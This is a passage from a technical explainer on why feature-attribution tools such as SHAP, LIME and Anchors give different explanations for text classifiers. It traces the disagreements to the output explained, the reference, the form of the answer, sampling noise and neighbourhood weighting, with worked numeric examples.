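The default outputs make a mismatch likely. SHAP's explainer for linear models explains the log-odds, text LIME explains a probability, and Anchors explains a label. Someone who gives a logistic regression to SHAP's general interface and the model's probability function to LIME is therefore comparing explanations of different outputs without choosing to. The same can happen with SHAP's linear explainer and Kernel SHAP, unless the user sets Kernel SHAP's "logit" link, as in Seldon's *Handling categorical variables with KernelSHAP*. Even then, the results can differ when the background data has several rows, because Kernel SHAP averages the probabilities before converting them to log-odds. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that the log-odds of an average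 probability need not equal the average log-odds.

Passing the unaltered review through the exact function that each tool received shows whether the tools explain the same output. For the three-word review, a result of 2 means log-odds, 0.881 means probability and 1 means the label. If only the finished Shapley values are available, adding them to the tool's base value, which is its output with every feature absent, recovers the output. Here the sum is −1 + 3 + 1 − 1 = 2 for log-odds and 0.269 + 0.59 + 0.16 − 0.14 = 0.88 for probability. If the outputs differ, the next step is to rerun one tool on the other's output.

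Kumar and Chandran recommend choosing which output to explain based on how the model is used. For example, a bank that accepts or rejects applications should explain the decision, and one that estimates a default rate should explain the probability. They also warn that Shapley values for a decision jump at the boundary, so two nearly identical applications can get very different values. Log-odds are the better choice for tracing a disagreement on a logistic regression, because the coefficients provide a known answer on that scale.

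### The reference: what an absent word is compared with

Two tools can rank words in opposite orders even when both explain the log-odds of the same linear model without sampling error. Suppose a review contains the words "good" and "service", and the model's features record only whether each word is present. "Good" has a coefficient of 1 and occurs in 30% of the background reviews, while "service" has a coefficient of 1.5 and occurs in 90%.

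| Word | Coefficient | Share of background reviews | Score with deletion | Score with background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 1 | 30% | 1 | 1 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.70 |
| service | 1.5 | 90% | 1.5 | 1.5 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.15 |

Deletion ranks "service" first, while SHAP with the background reviews ranks "good" first by a wide margin. Nine in ten background reviews contain "service", so when SHAP treats the word as absent, an average of 1.35 units of its 1.5-unit contribution remains. Restoring the word adds only the other 0.15 units, which is its Shapley value because the model is additive.

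Both columns are correct. Deleting "service" from the review would lower the log-odds by 1.5. But almost every review mentions service, so the word explains little of why this review scores higher than a typical one.

A background can give large scores to words missing from the review. If this review didn't mention "service", the word would get 1.5 × (0 − 0.9) = −1.35 and would top the SHAP list. A missing negative word gets a positive score. If "bad" has a coefficient of −2 and occurs in 20% of reviews, it gets a score of +0.40 when it is absent. According to SHAP's example with a logistic regression on film reviews, absent words such as "bad" are often as important as the words present. Dropping absent words from the SHAP list makes it look more like LIME's, but the remaining words still have their averages subtracted.

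The same shift occurs in naive Bayes, another simple text classifier, which adds up one log-odds contribution per feature. *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (Lemaire and Clérot, 2026) shows that in a two-class model, each feature's Shapley value is its contribution minus its average contribution over the training population. Each feature's average is the same for every document, so subtracting it can reorder the features within a document but doesn't change the difference between two documents' values for any feature.

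This can be tested by subtracting the SHAP score of "service" from its deletion score in several reviews. If the methods differ only in their reference, the gap is always 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35, even in reviews that don't mention service, where the deletion score is 0 and the SHAP score is −1.35. Sampling noise would make the gap vary from run to run, and a difference in output would generally make it depend on the other words in the review. If the gap is always 1.35, replacing the background with a single row of zeros should close it. With TF-IDF features, the deletion score should come from the wrapper function used in the earlier control.

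Seldon's example shows that a difference in reference can easily be mistaken for an approximation error. Seldon uses Kernel SHAP, with a background of 100 people, to explain a logistic regression that predicts income from census records, and compares the results with values it calls exact. The two agree on the top three features, but Race ranks sixth in the exact values and last of twelve in Kernel SHAP's. Seldon attributes the difference to the small background and the approximate calculation, and recommends using exact values where possible.

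The code suggests another cause. It calculates the "exact" values as coefficient × value, without subtracting the background average, so the example compares scores measured from zero with scores measured from that average. Of the 100 people in the background, 89 are White, as are 105 of the 128 people whose predictions the example explains. Without subtraction, the column that marks a person as White has an average absolute score of 0.82 times its coefficient. With subtraction, the absolute score is 0.11 times the coefficient for White people and 0.89 times for everyone else, which averages 0.25 times. A larger background wouldn't restore the column's rank, because 85% of the training data is White and the average would still be only about 0.27 times. Approximation error may have contributed, but the difference in references would probably cause a large fall on its own.

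The background can also introduce sampling error. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP* uses SHAP's exact explainer for linear models but still has to set one option, because the library otherwise draws 100 random rows, without a fixed seed, from any background larger than that. For a word that occurs in 30% of reviews, the share in 100 random rows has a standard error of about 0.046. The "exact" score of "good" could then easily be 0.65 in one run and 0.75 in the next.

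When the model isn't additive, changing the reference does more than shift each score by a constant. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a product of two features, each equal to 1. In text, this is a model that returns 1 only if "very" and "good" are both present. If the reference contains neither word, each gets a score of one half. If the reference already contains "very", then "very" gets 0 and "good" gets 1, because adding "good" is the only remaining change. Both results are correct. A reference can also account for which words tend to occur together, and this changes the scores again.

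### The form of the answer: shares of credit or a sufficient set

Even when two methods explain the same output against the same reference, one may divide credit among words while the other looks for a group of words that is enough by itself for the prediction. *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) shows this difference with a hypothetical sentiment model. The model checks a review for three terms in order and returns the score for the first one it finds: 0.9 for "very good", 0.7 for "nice" and 0.6 for "good". If it finds none of them, it returns 0.

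The model returns 0.9 for "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good". Only three of the words affect the output, and they can be added to the input in six orders. The table shows how much each word adds to the output in each order.

| Order of arrival | nice | very | good |
|---|---|---|---|
| nice, very, good | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 |
| nice, good, very | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 |
| very, nice, good | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 |
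| very, good, nice | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| good, nice, very | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| good, very, nice | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.367 | 0.117 | 0.417 |

Camburu and colleagues print 0.116 for "very", but the exact value is 0.7/6. By these scores, "nice" matters about three times as much as "very", but the smallest sufficient set is {very, good}, which excludes "nice". Those two words keep the output at 0.9 on their own, while "good" alone gives 0.6 and "very" alone gives 0.

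The model doesn't check for "nice" if the review contains "very good", so "nice" gets credit only from the four orders in which it is added before that phrase is complete. Leave-one-out removes words only from the full review. It gives 0.2 each to "very" and "good" and 0 to "nice", which matches the sufficient set. So a method that returns scores can agree with one that returns a set and disagree with another that returns scores.

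Lopardo and Garreau give a similar example with the rule "(w1 and w2) or w3", applied to a review that contains all three words. LIME gives equal positive scores to w1 and w2 and a higher score to w3. Anchors returns only w3, because it is shorter than the pair w1 and w2, which would also guarantee the prediction. Lopardo and Garreau found that when the three words are "not", "bad" and "good", Anchors gives the same answer for this rule as for a model that checks only for "good".

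A third rule makes the case for scores less clear than it looks. The table applies three rules to a review that contains "good", "not" and "bad" once each, with deletion as the reference and the label as the output.

| Rule for a positive label | Shapley values (good, not, bad) | Leave-one-out (good, not, bad) | Shortest anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | good |
| good, or both not and bad | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 0, 0, 0 | good |
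| good, and either not or bad | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 1, 0, 0 | good with not, or good with bad |

No single column distinguishes all three rules, but any two together do. The Shapley values are the same for the second and third rules, even though "good" is enough by itself under only one of them. The leave-one-out results are the same for the first and third rules, and the anchor is the same for the first and second.

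#### The case for sufficient sets

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) argues that a selected set of features answers a "Why?" question, because the prediction stays the same as long as those features keep their values. Scores give the relative importance of features, and the paper argues that SHAP's scores can get even this wrong.

One of their examples has two features that can each be 0 or 1. The model returns 1 whenever the first feature is 1. When the first feature is 0, it returns 1.5 if the second is 1 and −0.5 if the second is 0. Both features are 1 in the case to be explained, so the first guarantees the output of 1 and the second has no influence as long as the first stays put. SHAP needs the average output for each set of known features, with all combinations equally likely:

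- With neither feature known, the average is 0.75.
- With only the first known, it is 1.
- With only the second known, it is 1.25.
- With both known, it is 1.

The first feature raises the average by 0.25 if it is added before the second and lowers it by 0.25 if it is added after, so its score is 0. The second feature's score is ½ × (0.5 + 0) = 0.25, which is the whole difference between the output and the average. A reader who used these scores to find which feature settled the prediction would wrongly pick the second.

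*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) concludes from results of this kind that Shapley values are fundamentally flawed as explanations, but the example supports a narrower claim. The score of exactly zero depends on the reference. With zeros in place of the background, the first feature gets 0.5 and the second gets 1. This order is still wrong for someone asking what guarantees the output, but the first feature no longer looks irrelevant. The cancellation also requires a feature that raises the output in some contexts and lowers it in others. In a logistic regression on word presence, a word always pushes the output in the same direction, so its effects can't cancel. The objection therefore matters more for rules and trees than for the linear models that many people first use to compare these tools.

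#### The case for shares of credit

A sufficient set can leave out words that the model used. Camburu and colleagues describe a model that adds up the sentiment about each aspect of a beer, with "amazing" worth 1, "good" 0.6 and "bad" −0.6. For a beer with an amazing appearance, a good smell and a bad taste, the total is 1, and {amazing, appearance} is sufficient because the smell and the taste cancel out. Shapley values do include the words this set omits, with 0.40 for "good" and −0.23 for "bad". But they also misrepresent the model, because "smell" gets 0.15 and "taste" 0.03 even though the model treats all aspects alike.

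Scores also avoid an arbitrary choice between sets. Once the output and the reference are fixed, each word has only one Shapley value. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) notes that other kinds of explanation can have several valid answers. In another of Camburu and colleagues' models, which scores only taste, "Tastes good, refreshing" has two smallest sufficient sets, {"good"} and {"refreshing"}. Many tools return only one of them, so if two runs of such a tool return different sets, both may be right.

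Lundberg and Lee also appealed to intuition by asking 52 people to divide a payment among three people, where the payment equalled the highest of their individual scores of 5, 4 and 0. The most common answer was 3, 2 and 0, which are the Shapley values. This is weak evidence that people want an explanation of a classifier to divide credit the same way, because dividing money prompts people to think about fairness.

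Deleting words can mislead both kinds of method. The taste model assigns each sentiment word to the nearest aspect. In "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing", deleting "smell" makes the model assign the second "amazing" to taste. "Tastes" and the second "amazing" therefore form a sufficient set, even though the model doesn't pair them when it reads the full text. The Shapley values are more helpful here, with 0.42 for the first "amazing" and 0.08 for the second. For a model that scores only smell, the sufficient set is more helpful in "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell". It is {peculiar, smell}, which is what the model used, while the Shapley values give "horrible" (−0.14) about as much weight as "peculiar" (−0.13).

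#### When both answers are true

For the review with "nice" and "very good", the words "very" and "good" are enough for 0.9, and "nice" adds 0.367 on average over all orders. Both statements are true, and they conflict only if someone reads each as a list of the words the model used. Camburu and colleagues leave the choice to the user and suggest that the two kinds of explanation can be more informative together. In "The movie was good, it was actually nice", the Shapley values are 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good", and the sufficient set is {nice}. Together, the values and the set show that "good" is redundant here but would matter if "nice" were missing.

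The choice is easier with a definite purpose. Someone who wants to know whether a prediction would survive edits to the rest of the text needs a sufficient set. Someone who wants to know the effect of one particular edit needs leave-one-out, since deleting "nice" from the first review changes nothing even though the word has a score of 0.367. Shapley values suit someone who wants to divide the whole output among the words, including words that back up others.

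You can test whether the form of the answer explains a disagreement by checking each explanation against its own definition. The precision test described earlier works for a sufficient set. For the scores, you can list the model's outputs for every combination of the few words that matter and recalculate the averages by hand, as in the table of six orders. If both explanations pass, there is no error left to find. If one fails, the next step is to examine its sampling or search.

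## Random sampling: how much of the difference is noise

Two methods can explain the same output against the same reference and still give different scores, because each runs the model on only a random sample of the possible altered reviews. This part of a disagreement is easy to measure by running the same method more than once, since each run draws a different sample.

### Where chance enters

LIME and Anchors always use random samples, and Kernel SHAP does so when a review has too many subsets of words to try them all. Leave-one-out uses no random sampling, so its scores don't change between runs.

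Chance also affects the output when a tool shows only a few words and two words have nearly equal scores, and when Anchors must choose among several equally good rules. Fixing the random seed makes the output repeatable but doesn't reduce the sampling error, because every run uses the same draw.

The model always gives the same altered review the same probability, so it adds no noise. LIME's scores vary because a linear surrogate usually can't match every output, so the best fit depends on which samples LIME drew. For the log-odds of the three-word review, the surrogate matches every output, so the scores don't vary. This is why the additive control works.

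### How large the error in a score is

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, derive an approximate standard error for a coefficient in a LIME or Kernel SHAP regression:

standard error ≈ 2s / √(π̄ · n)

Here n is the number of samples, π̄ is their average weight, and s² is the weighted average of the surrogate's squared errors. Halving the standard error takes four times as many samples. The 2 comes from assuming that each word is kept with probability one half. The feature marking the word's presence then has a standard deviation of 1/2, and the standard error of a regression coefficient is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of its feature.

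The three-word review shows where s comes from. When LIME explains the probability, the surrogate predicts 0.44 for a review that contains only "friendly", while the model returns 0.50. For only "slow", the surrogate predicts 0.18 and the model returns 0.12. Only seven perturbed samples are possible, so we can calculate the large-sample standard errors directly: 0.116/√n for "good", 0.088/√n for "friendly" and 0.089/√n for "slow". The general formula gives 0.055/√n, which is too low, partly because text LIME doesn't delete each word by an independent coin flip. For text, it is safer to estimate the noise from the spread of repeated runs than from the formula.

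| Word | LIME, unlimited samples | Standard error, 100 samples | Standard error, 5,000 samples | Shapley value | Gap between methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.533 | 0.012 | 0.0016 | 0.585 | 0.05 |
| friendly | 0.090 | 0.009 | 0.0012 | 0.164 | 0.07 |
| slow | −0.169 | 0.009 | 0.0013 | −0.137 | 0.03 |

With 5,000 samples, each gap is at least 25 times the standard error. Even with 100 samples, the smallest gap is more than three times the standard error. Sampling noise is too small to explain this disagreement, and more samples won't remove it.

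Longer documents are harder. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that as the number of samples grows, LIME's scores settle on fixed values that depend only on the model, the document and the settings. They also give a number of samples that is enough to keep the total error below a chosen ε with high probability. For a model that outputs probabilities, and leaving aside constants and a logarithm, it grows like

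d⁹ · e^(10/ν²) / ε²

where d is the number of distinct words and ν is the kernel width. Doubling the number of distinct words multiplies the requirement by 512. At the default width of 0.25, the exponential factor alone is about 10⁶⁹, so no real run could meet it.

The requirement grows this fast because of how LIME computes its coefficients. It estimates a matrix and a list of averages from the samples, then multiplies the inverse of the matrix by the list. The matrix contains how often each pair of words survives together, with each sample counted by its weight, and the list contains the average output when each word survives. A longer document has more entries to estimate, and inverting the matrix can magnify their errors. A narrow kernel gives most samples almost no weight, so the estimates depend on only a few of them.

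The theorem gives a sufficient number of samples, but far fewer can work in practice. In Mardaoui and Garreau's 100-run tests, 5,000 samples kept the scores close to their theoretical values for reviews with 35 and 29 distinct words. Part of the overestimate probably comes from using the weight of an empty review, about 0.0003 at the default width, as a lower bound for every weight. They mention a sharper bound but don't pursue it.

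### Comparing each method with itself

The following test shows whether noise is large enough to explain a disagreement.

1. Run each method 20 to 100 times on the same review, changing only the random seed. Ask for the scores of all words.
2. Choose one measure of agreement, such as sign agreement on the top three words, and calculate it for every pair of runs of the same method. Twenty runs make 190 pairs.
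3. Calculate the same measure for every pair that takes one run from each method. Twenty runs of each make 400 pairs.
4. Compare the averages.

Suppose the average agreement is 0.95 between LIME runs, 0.90 between Kernel SHAP runs, and 0.60 between a LIME run and a Kernel SHAP run. The disagreement between the methods must then have a cause other than sampling noise. If the agreement between LIME runs were also only 0.60, LIME's own noise could explain the low agreement across methods. The methods might still differ, because this much noise can hide a real difference. The next step would be to increase the number of samples and repeat the test.

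Averaging each word's score over the runs also makes smaller differences between the methods visible, because the average of 20 runs has a standard error about 4.5 times smaller than that of a single run. With enough runs, almost any difference will stand out from the noise, so you need to decide how large a difference has to be to matter.

The choice of measure can decide this result too, so the measure should be fixed in advance. In *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods*, Burger and Walter (2025) replaced words in short texts with near-synonyms and checked whether LIME's explanation changed. On descriptions of medical symptoms averaging 29 words, one search method lowered the similarity between explanations to 50% in every case when they used Jaccard similarity, but in only 4% of cases when they weighted Jaccard similarity by LIME's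 scores. They changed the wording, but the choice of measure matters in the same way when only the seed changes.

For a short review, you can avoid sampling by running the model on every subset of the words. A review with 12 distinct words has 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, fewer than the 5,000 samples that LIME draws by default. With 16 words there are 65,536 subsets, which is still manageable for a logistic regression, but with 20 there are over a million.

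To reproduce LIME without noise, run the model on every subset and give a subset with k words missing the weight

π(k) / (d · C(d, k))

where π(k) is LIME's usual kernel weight and C(d, k) counts the possible sets of k words, as before. The denominator accounts for how often LIME would draw that subset, and the full review gets a weight of zero because LIME always deletes at least one word. An unpenalised regression with these weights gives the scores that LIME would reach with unlimited samples, which is how the LIME column in the table above was calculated. Running Kernel SHAP on every subset removes its noise too. For Anchors, if no word occurs twice, a rule's precision is the share of the subsets containing its words that keep the original label. Any difference left after this has a cause other than sampling.

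### How short lists magnify noise

A small change in scores can look large when a tool displays only a few words. Suppose two words have true scores of 0.101 and 0.099, each estimated with an independent standard error of 0.002. Their difference of 0.002 has a standard error of 0.0028, so the word with the lower true score ranks higher in about 24% of runs. If the list has room for only one of them, it will show a different word in those runs, even though no score has changed by much.

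The selection step can be unstable even when the scores contain no noise. *S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) gives an example with three independent features whose coefficients are 1, 0.75 and 0.7. An ordinary regression on 1,000 samples would recover these coefficients exactly every time, because the output is additive. The example instead uses the LASSO, a regression that penalises the absolute size of the coefficients and can add features one at a time. It picks the next feature by its correlation with the part of the output that is still unexplained. In about 20% of runs, it picked the third feature before the second, because chance correlations among the samples hid the small difference between their coefficients.

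LIME can use the LASSO to select features. For short lists, text LIME's default method also compares words on a random sample, though its error rate may differ. Zhou and colleagues found the problem on real data too. They ran LIME 100 times on one prediction of a breast cancer classifier, with 1,000 samples per run and five features displayed, and only three features appeared every time.

This is another reason to turn selection off when comparing methods. If the list must stay short, a word entering or leaving it should count as a real difference only if the word's score changed by more than the noise.

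### Ties between rules in Anchors

Anchors returns a rule without scores, so a near-tie is harder to see. When the model is confident, many small sets of words may each be enough to keep the label. Lopardo and colleagues point out that the official code doesn't choose the most precise of the shortest rules, so the choice among them is effectively random.

They tested this on logistic regressions trained on three sets of reviews. For each review that the model classified as positive, they ran Anchors 10 times and compared the words in each anchor with the same number of words ranked highest by coefficient × idf. The table gives the average Jaccard similarity.

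| Reviews included | Restaurants | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| All positive predictions | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Probability below 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Probability below 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

The overlap is higher for uncertain predictions, where fewer rules pass the precision threshold and Anchors has fewer options. This supports their explanation. If every anchor had one word and Anchors selected each of m valid words with equal probability, the average overlap with the top word would be 1/m. The IMDB figure of 0.32 is close to the value for m = 3.

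However, the table compares anchors with a ranking, so it doesn't directly show how much the anchors change between runs. Lopardo and colleagues give some evidence on this for a ten-layer neural network, again on restaurant reviews. The overlap had an average standard deviation of 0.17 across runs of the same review, compared with 0.39 across all runs and reviews. For half of the reviews, the overlap didn't vary at all. The anchors for those reviews may still have differed between runs, because ten different anchors can all have zero overlap with the top words.

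Sampling error can also put an irrelevant word into an anchor. In another test, Lopardo and colleagues set the coefficient of "indie" to zero in a logistic regression and ran Anchors 100 times on one review. "Indie" still appeared in four anchors. They proved that an exhaustive search with exact precisions would never include such a word, so the error must come from the estimated precisions or the shortened search. An estimate from 100 samples has a standard error of about 0.02 when the true precision is 0.95, so it can't reliably separate a rule with a precision of 0.94 from one with 0.96.

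This problem grows with length, though much more slowly than in the theorem for LIME. Lopardo and colleagues show that the estimated precisions of all possible anchors are accurate enough if the number of samples is well above b/ε², where b is the number of words in the review and ε is the allowed shortfall in precision, normally 0.05. That is 4,400 for an 11-word review and about 53,000 for a 133-word review, the average lengths in their restaurant and Yelp data. They also compared the default code with an exhaustive search that still used estimated precisions. For logistic regressions, the Jaccard similarity between their results was 0.90 on the restaurant reviews and 0.71 on the longer Yelp reviews.

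If two runs of Anchors return different rules, you can apply the precision test described earlier to each. If both pass and are equally short, they are tied and both are valid. If only one passes, the other resulted from sampling error.

### When repeatable explanations are wrong

Scores that vary little between runs can still be wrong. For example, LIME's ridge penalty can bias them. With 100 samples of the three-word review and the default penalty of 1, the scores centre on about 0.45 for "good", 0.05 for "friendly" and −0.19 for "slow", instead of 0.53, 0.09 and −0.17. ("Slow" moves away from zero because the regression fits all three coefficients together.) The shift for "good" is about seven times its standard error, so repeated runs would give similar but wrong values.

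Averaging runs doesn't remove this error, because every run has it. One run with 2,000 samples would give "good" a score of about 0.527, while the average of 20 runs with 100 samples each would stay near 0.45. With 5,000 samples, this error is only about 0.002.

Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) argue in *OptiLIME* that LIME doesn't need the penalty, because ridge regression is useful when the data are noisy, but the outputs LIME fits come straight from the model. They found that the penalty does the most damage when the kernel is narrow, because the samples then have so little weight that the penalty dominates the fit and pulls the coefficients towards zero. Their example uses a single numerical feature, but small weights have the same effect on text.

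Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, studied repeatability on text and artificial data. For text, they trained two naive Bayes classifiers on TF-IDF values from the 20 Newsgroups collection of online posts. One separated posts about electronics from those about cryptography (test accuracy 0.92), and the other separated posts about atheism from those about Christianity (0.91). The researchers kept common words such as "the" in the vocabulary to see whether the models used them.

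Zhang and colleagues then ran LIME 100 times on each of two posts from the electronics and cryptography data and recorded the three words it selected in each run. For the first post, LIME selected "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" every time, and they considered all three relevant. For the second post, they found the selected words uninformative, except for "information". On the atheism and Christianity data, they recorded six words per run. The selection could change from run to run, and many of the frequently selected words were again uninformative.

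Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model looks credible on some documents and not on others. But an uninformative word can still be a correct explanation, because the classifier may have relied on it. Calculating each word's contribution to the log-odds from the trained naive Bayes model would show whether it did. They don't report comparing these contributions with LIME's explanations, so the experiment doesn't show whether LIME chose the wrong words for the second post or the model used poor evidence.

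Their artificial data give a clearer case. Each point had eight numerical features. A known decision tree used the first three to divide the points into six groups, and within each group, three features determined the label. Zhang and colleagues trained a random forest and a gradient boosting model, both of which combine many decision trees, then ran LIME 100 times on one point from each group. At the default settings, LIME mostly selected the three features that the known tree used to form the groups, and in several groups it largely missed the features that determined the label.

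For numerical data, LIME draws samples from a normal distribution around the point, with a spread based on the training data. Zhang and colleagues reduced this spread to a tenth for a point in one of the groups, and LIME then recovered the three features that mattered locally, features 5 to 7. The feature used for splitting dropped out of the explanation for the random forest but still appeared for gradient boosting. The default spread had therefore favoured features that mattered across the whole dataset, and more runs at that spread would have given much the same result.

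With features between 0 and 1 and coefficients of 1, the labelling rule the paper gives for this experiment would assign every point the same label. The four-feature version divides the points into quadrants, so the actual data were probably centred on zero. The effect of the spread is still informative, but the experiment would be hard to reproduce from the description.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS's risk ratings and ran LIME 50 times on each of two defendants rated high risk. LIME consistently selected the same five features, including race and age. They call these explanations trustworthy because the results varied little between runs and matched across the two defendants. That is not enough, because the artificial data show that LIME can also consistently favour the wrong features.

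### Ways to reduce the noise

Drawing more samples is the simplest remedy. In *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier*, Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2025) used LIME to explain how a neural network classified cancer pathology reports of up to 3,000 tokens. With the default 5,000 samples, the explanations changed between runs. After rerunning LIME on hundreds of reports, they judged that about 50,000 samples per report was close to the minimum for repeatable results. They don't give a measure of agreement, so the figure is a practical estimate for their data.

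Taking ten times as many samples reduces the standard error by a factor of about 3.2. For Dhaubhadel and colleagues, it also raised the time per report from a few seconds to a few minutes, or roughly 80 hours for 1,000 reports. They switched to a version of Gradient × Input that took 50 minutes for the same number. Gradient × Input uses no random sampling, but it also explains the prediction differently, so switching to it doesn't show whether two explanations disagree because of noise. Computing time is less of a problem with a simple model. LIME took 0.2 to 0.7 seconds per review in the logistic regression tests described earlier, so 50,000 samples should take about 2 to 7 seconds.

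Zhou and colleagues' S-LIME method increases the number of samples only when the choice of feature is in doubt. Before adding a feature, it tests whether the two strongest candidates would probably rank in the same order in a new sample. If the test is inconclusive, S-LIME estimates how many samples it needs and starts again. For example, if the test gives a p-value of 0.20 and the user requires 0.05, the number of samples rises by a factor of (1.645/0.842)² ≈ 3.8. The user also sets a maximum, because two features with exactly equal effects would otherwise keep the procedure running forever.

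Zhou and colleagues didn't test S-LIME on text, but they measured how consistently LIME and S-LIME selected the same features over 20 runs on each of 50 test cases. On the breast cancer data, the average Jaccard similarity for the top five features was 0.80 with LIME and 0.84 with S-LIME. On hospital records used to predict sepsis, with 600 features, it rose from 0.34 to 0.99. LIME used 1,000 samples, while S-LIME could use up to 10,000 on the first dataset and 100,000 on the second, so much of the improvement comes from extra sampling. S-LIME's advantage is that it determines when the extra samples are needed.

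BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, from Slack and colleagues, add an interval to each score. The scores themselves are the same as those of an ordinary LIME or Kernel SHAP regression with the same samples, weights and penalty. After a small first batch of S samples, the methods also estimate how many more are needed:

additional samples = 4s² / [π̄ · (W/z)²] − S

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Slack and colleagues call W the width of the interval, but in this formula it is the distance from the centre to one end. For images of the digit 4, the estimate ranged from 200 to 5,000 samples at the lowest level of certainty they tested, and up to 20,000 at higher levels. A fixed number of samples is therefore wasteful for some inputs and too small for others.

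To test the intervals, Slack and colleagues calculated them from 100 samples and checked how often they contained the scores from 10,000 samples. Across tabular and image data, the 95% intervals contained those scores in 91% to 97% of cases for BayesLIME and 88% to 98% for BayesSHAP. This is good evidence that the intervals describe sampling noise on such data. But the 10,000-sample scores came from the same method with the same kernel, so an interval can be narrow and accurate by this test even when the surrogate describes the model poorly.

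## The neighbourhood: which altered texts count, and how much

Even without sampling noise, "friendly" has a LIME score of 0.090 and a Shapley value of 0.164 on the probability scale, because the two methods weight the same eight combinations of words differently.

### Sampling and weighting work together

How much a text counts depends on how often the method draws it and how much weight the method gives it. With unlimited samples, only the product of the two matters. For the three-word review, text LIME's weights of 0.764, 0.240 and 0.0003 mean that single deletions carry 76.1% of the total weight, double deletions 23.9% and the empty review 0.03%. A tool that drew samples in these proportions and weighted them equally would converge to the same scores. Tan, Tian and Li (2023) prove the general result in *GLIME*.

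Two tools with the same kernel width can therefore have different neighbourhoods. Text LIME picks the number of words to delete uniformly at random, so for a text with 20 distinct words, a quarter of its samples lose five words or fewer. Interpreto's version of LIME instead gives each word a 50% chance of deletion, so only 2% of its samples lose that few.

### Three averages of the same effects

The neighbourhood matters because a word's effect on the probability depends on which other words are present. This dependence is called interaction. The table shows how much "friendly" and "slow" each change the probability in every possible context, and how much weight three methods give each context.

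| Other words present | Effect of "friendly" | Effect of "slow" | Leave-one-out weight | Shapley weight | Banzhaf weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.231 | −0.150 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| only "good" | 0.072 | −0.150 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| only "slow" or only "friendly" | 0.150 | −0.231 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| both others | 0.150 | −0.072 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

The Banzhaf value, originally a measure of voting power, is the unweighted average of a word's effects over all sets of other words. An ordinary regression gives the same value when all eight texts have equal weight.

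The two words have the same four effect sizes because their coefficients are 1 and −1. They move the log-odds across the same four intervals of the logistic curve, in opposite directions. Their average effects differ because the sizes occur in different contexts.

| Word | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.612 | 0.585 | 0.572 |
| friendly | 0.150 | 0.164 | 0.151 |
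| slow | −0.072 | −0.137 | −0.151 |
| Sum | 0.690 | 0.612 | 0.572 |

Leave-one-out makes "friendly" twice as important as "slow", the Shapley value makes it about 1.2 times as important, and the Banzhaf value makes them equal. All the scores are exact. The three columns would be identical if computed on the log-odds, which have no interaction.

Only the Shapley column adds up to 0.612, the difference between the model's outputs for the full and empty reviews, so checking the sum can help identify an unlabelled set of scores.

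In a longer review, the three methods weight contexts very differently. With 20 distinct words, the Shapley value gives a total weight of 1/20 to each possible number of other words present, from none to 19. The Banzhaf value gives 35% of its weight to contexts with 9 or 10 other words, and only 1/524,288 to the leave-one-out difference. If the model returned an odd probability for the text that lacks only "slow", the leave-one-out score of "slow" would change by the full error, its Shapley value by a twentieth of the error, and its Banzhaf value by almost nothing. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) ranks the methods similarly by one measure of robustness, with Banzhaf the most robust and leave-one-out the least. By another measure, which limits the largest change in any single output, the three methods have the same worst case.

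### The two ends of LIME's kernel

Lin and colleagues also worked out where LIME's kernel fits among these averages, assuming an unpenalized regression over all subsets of the features. If the kernel is very wide, every subset has nearly the same weight, and the coefficients approach the Banzhaf values. If it is very narrow, the untouched text far outweighs the texts with one deletion, which far outweigh those with two. The linear model then has to match the untouched text and the single deletions, so its coefficients are the leave-one-out scores. They support the narrow limit with an argument and numerical checks, but don't prove it.

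Lin and colleagues conclude that LIME's default settings come close to the Banzhaf value, but for text this needs two corrections. First, they take the default width to be σ² = 25, which would make the weights almost equal. In the code, the 25 applies to distances multiplied by 100, so the default in their notation is σ² = 2 × 0.25² = 0.125. Second, text LIME doesn't draw all subsets equally often.

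The next table shows both corrections at work on the three-word review, with unlimited samples and no penalty.

| Kernel width ν | good | friendly | slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.533 | 0.071 | −0.151 |
| 0.25 (default) | 0.533 | 0.090 | −0.169 |
| 0.5 | 0.555 | 0.127 | −0.162 |
| 1 | 0.569 | 0.146 | −0.152 |
| very wide | 0.572 | 0.151 | −0.150 |

At the wide limit, the scores are almost equal to the Banzhaf values, but at the narrow limit they don't match the leave-one-out scores. At a width of 0.1, "slow" has about twice the absolute score of "friendly", whereas leave-one-out gives "friendly" the larger absolute score.

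This happens because text LIME always deletes at least one word, so the untouched review is never among its random samples. The samples with one deletion determine the differences between the scores. For example, "good" is 0.462 above "friendly" in both the narrow limit and leave-one-out. But the overall level of the scores depends on the few samples with two deletions. The line predicts 0.802 for the untouched review, where the model returns 0.881, and every score is 0.079 lower than its leave-one-out score. Adding the untouched review to the samples, even once, restores the leave-one-out scores when the kernel is narrow enough. The shift equals the average interaction over all pairs of words, so it is smaller in long reviews where few pairs interact.

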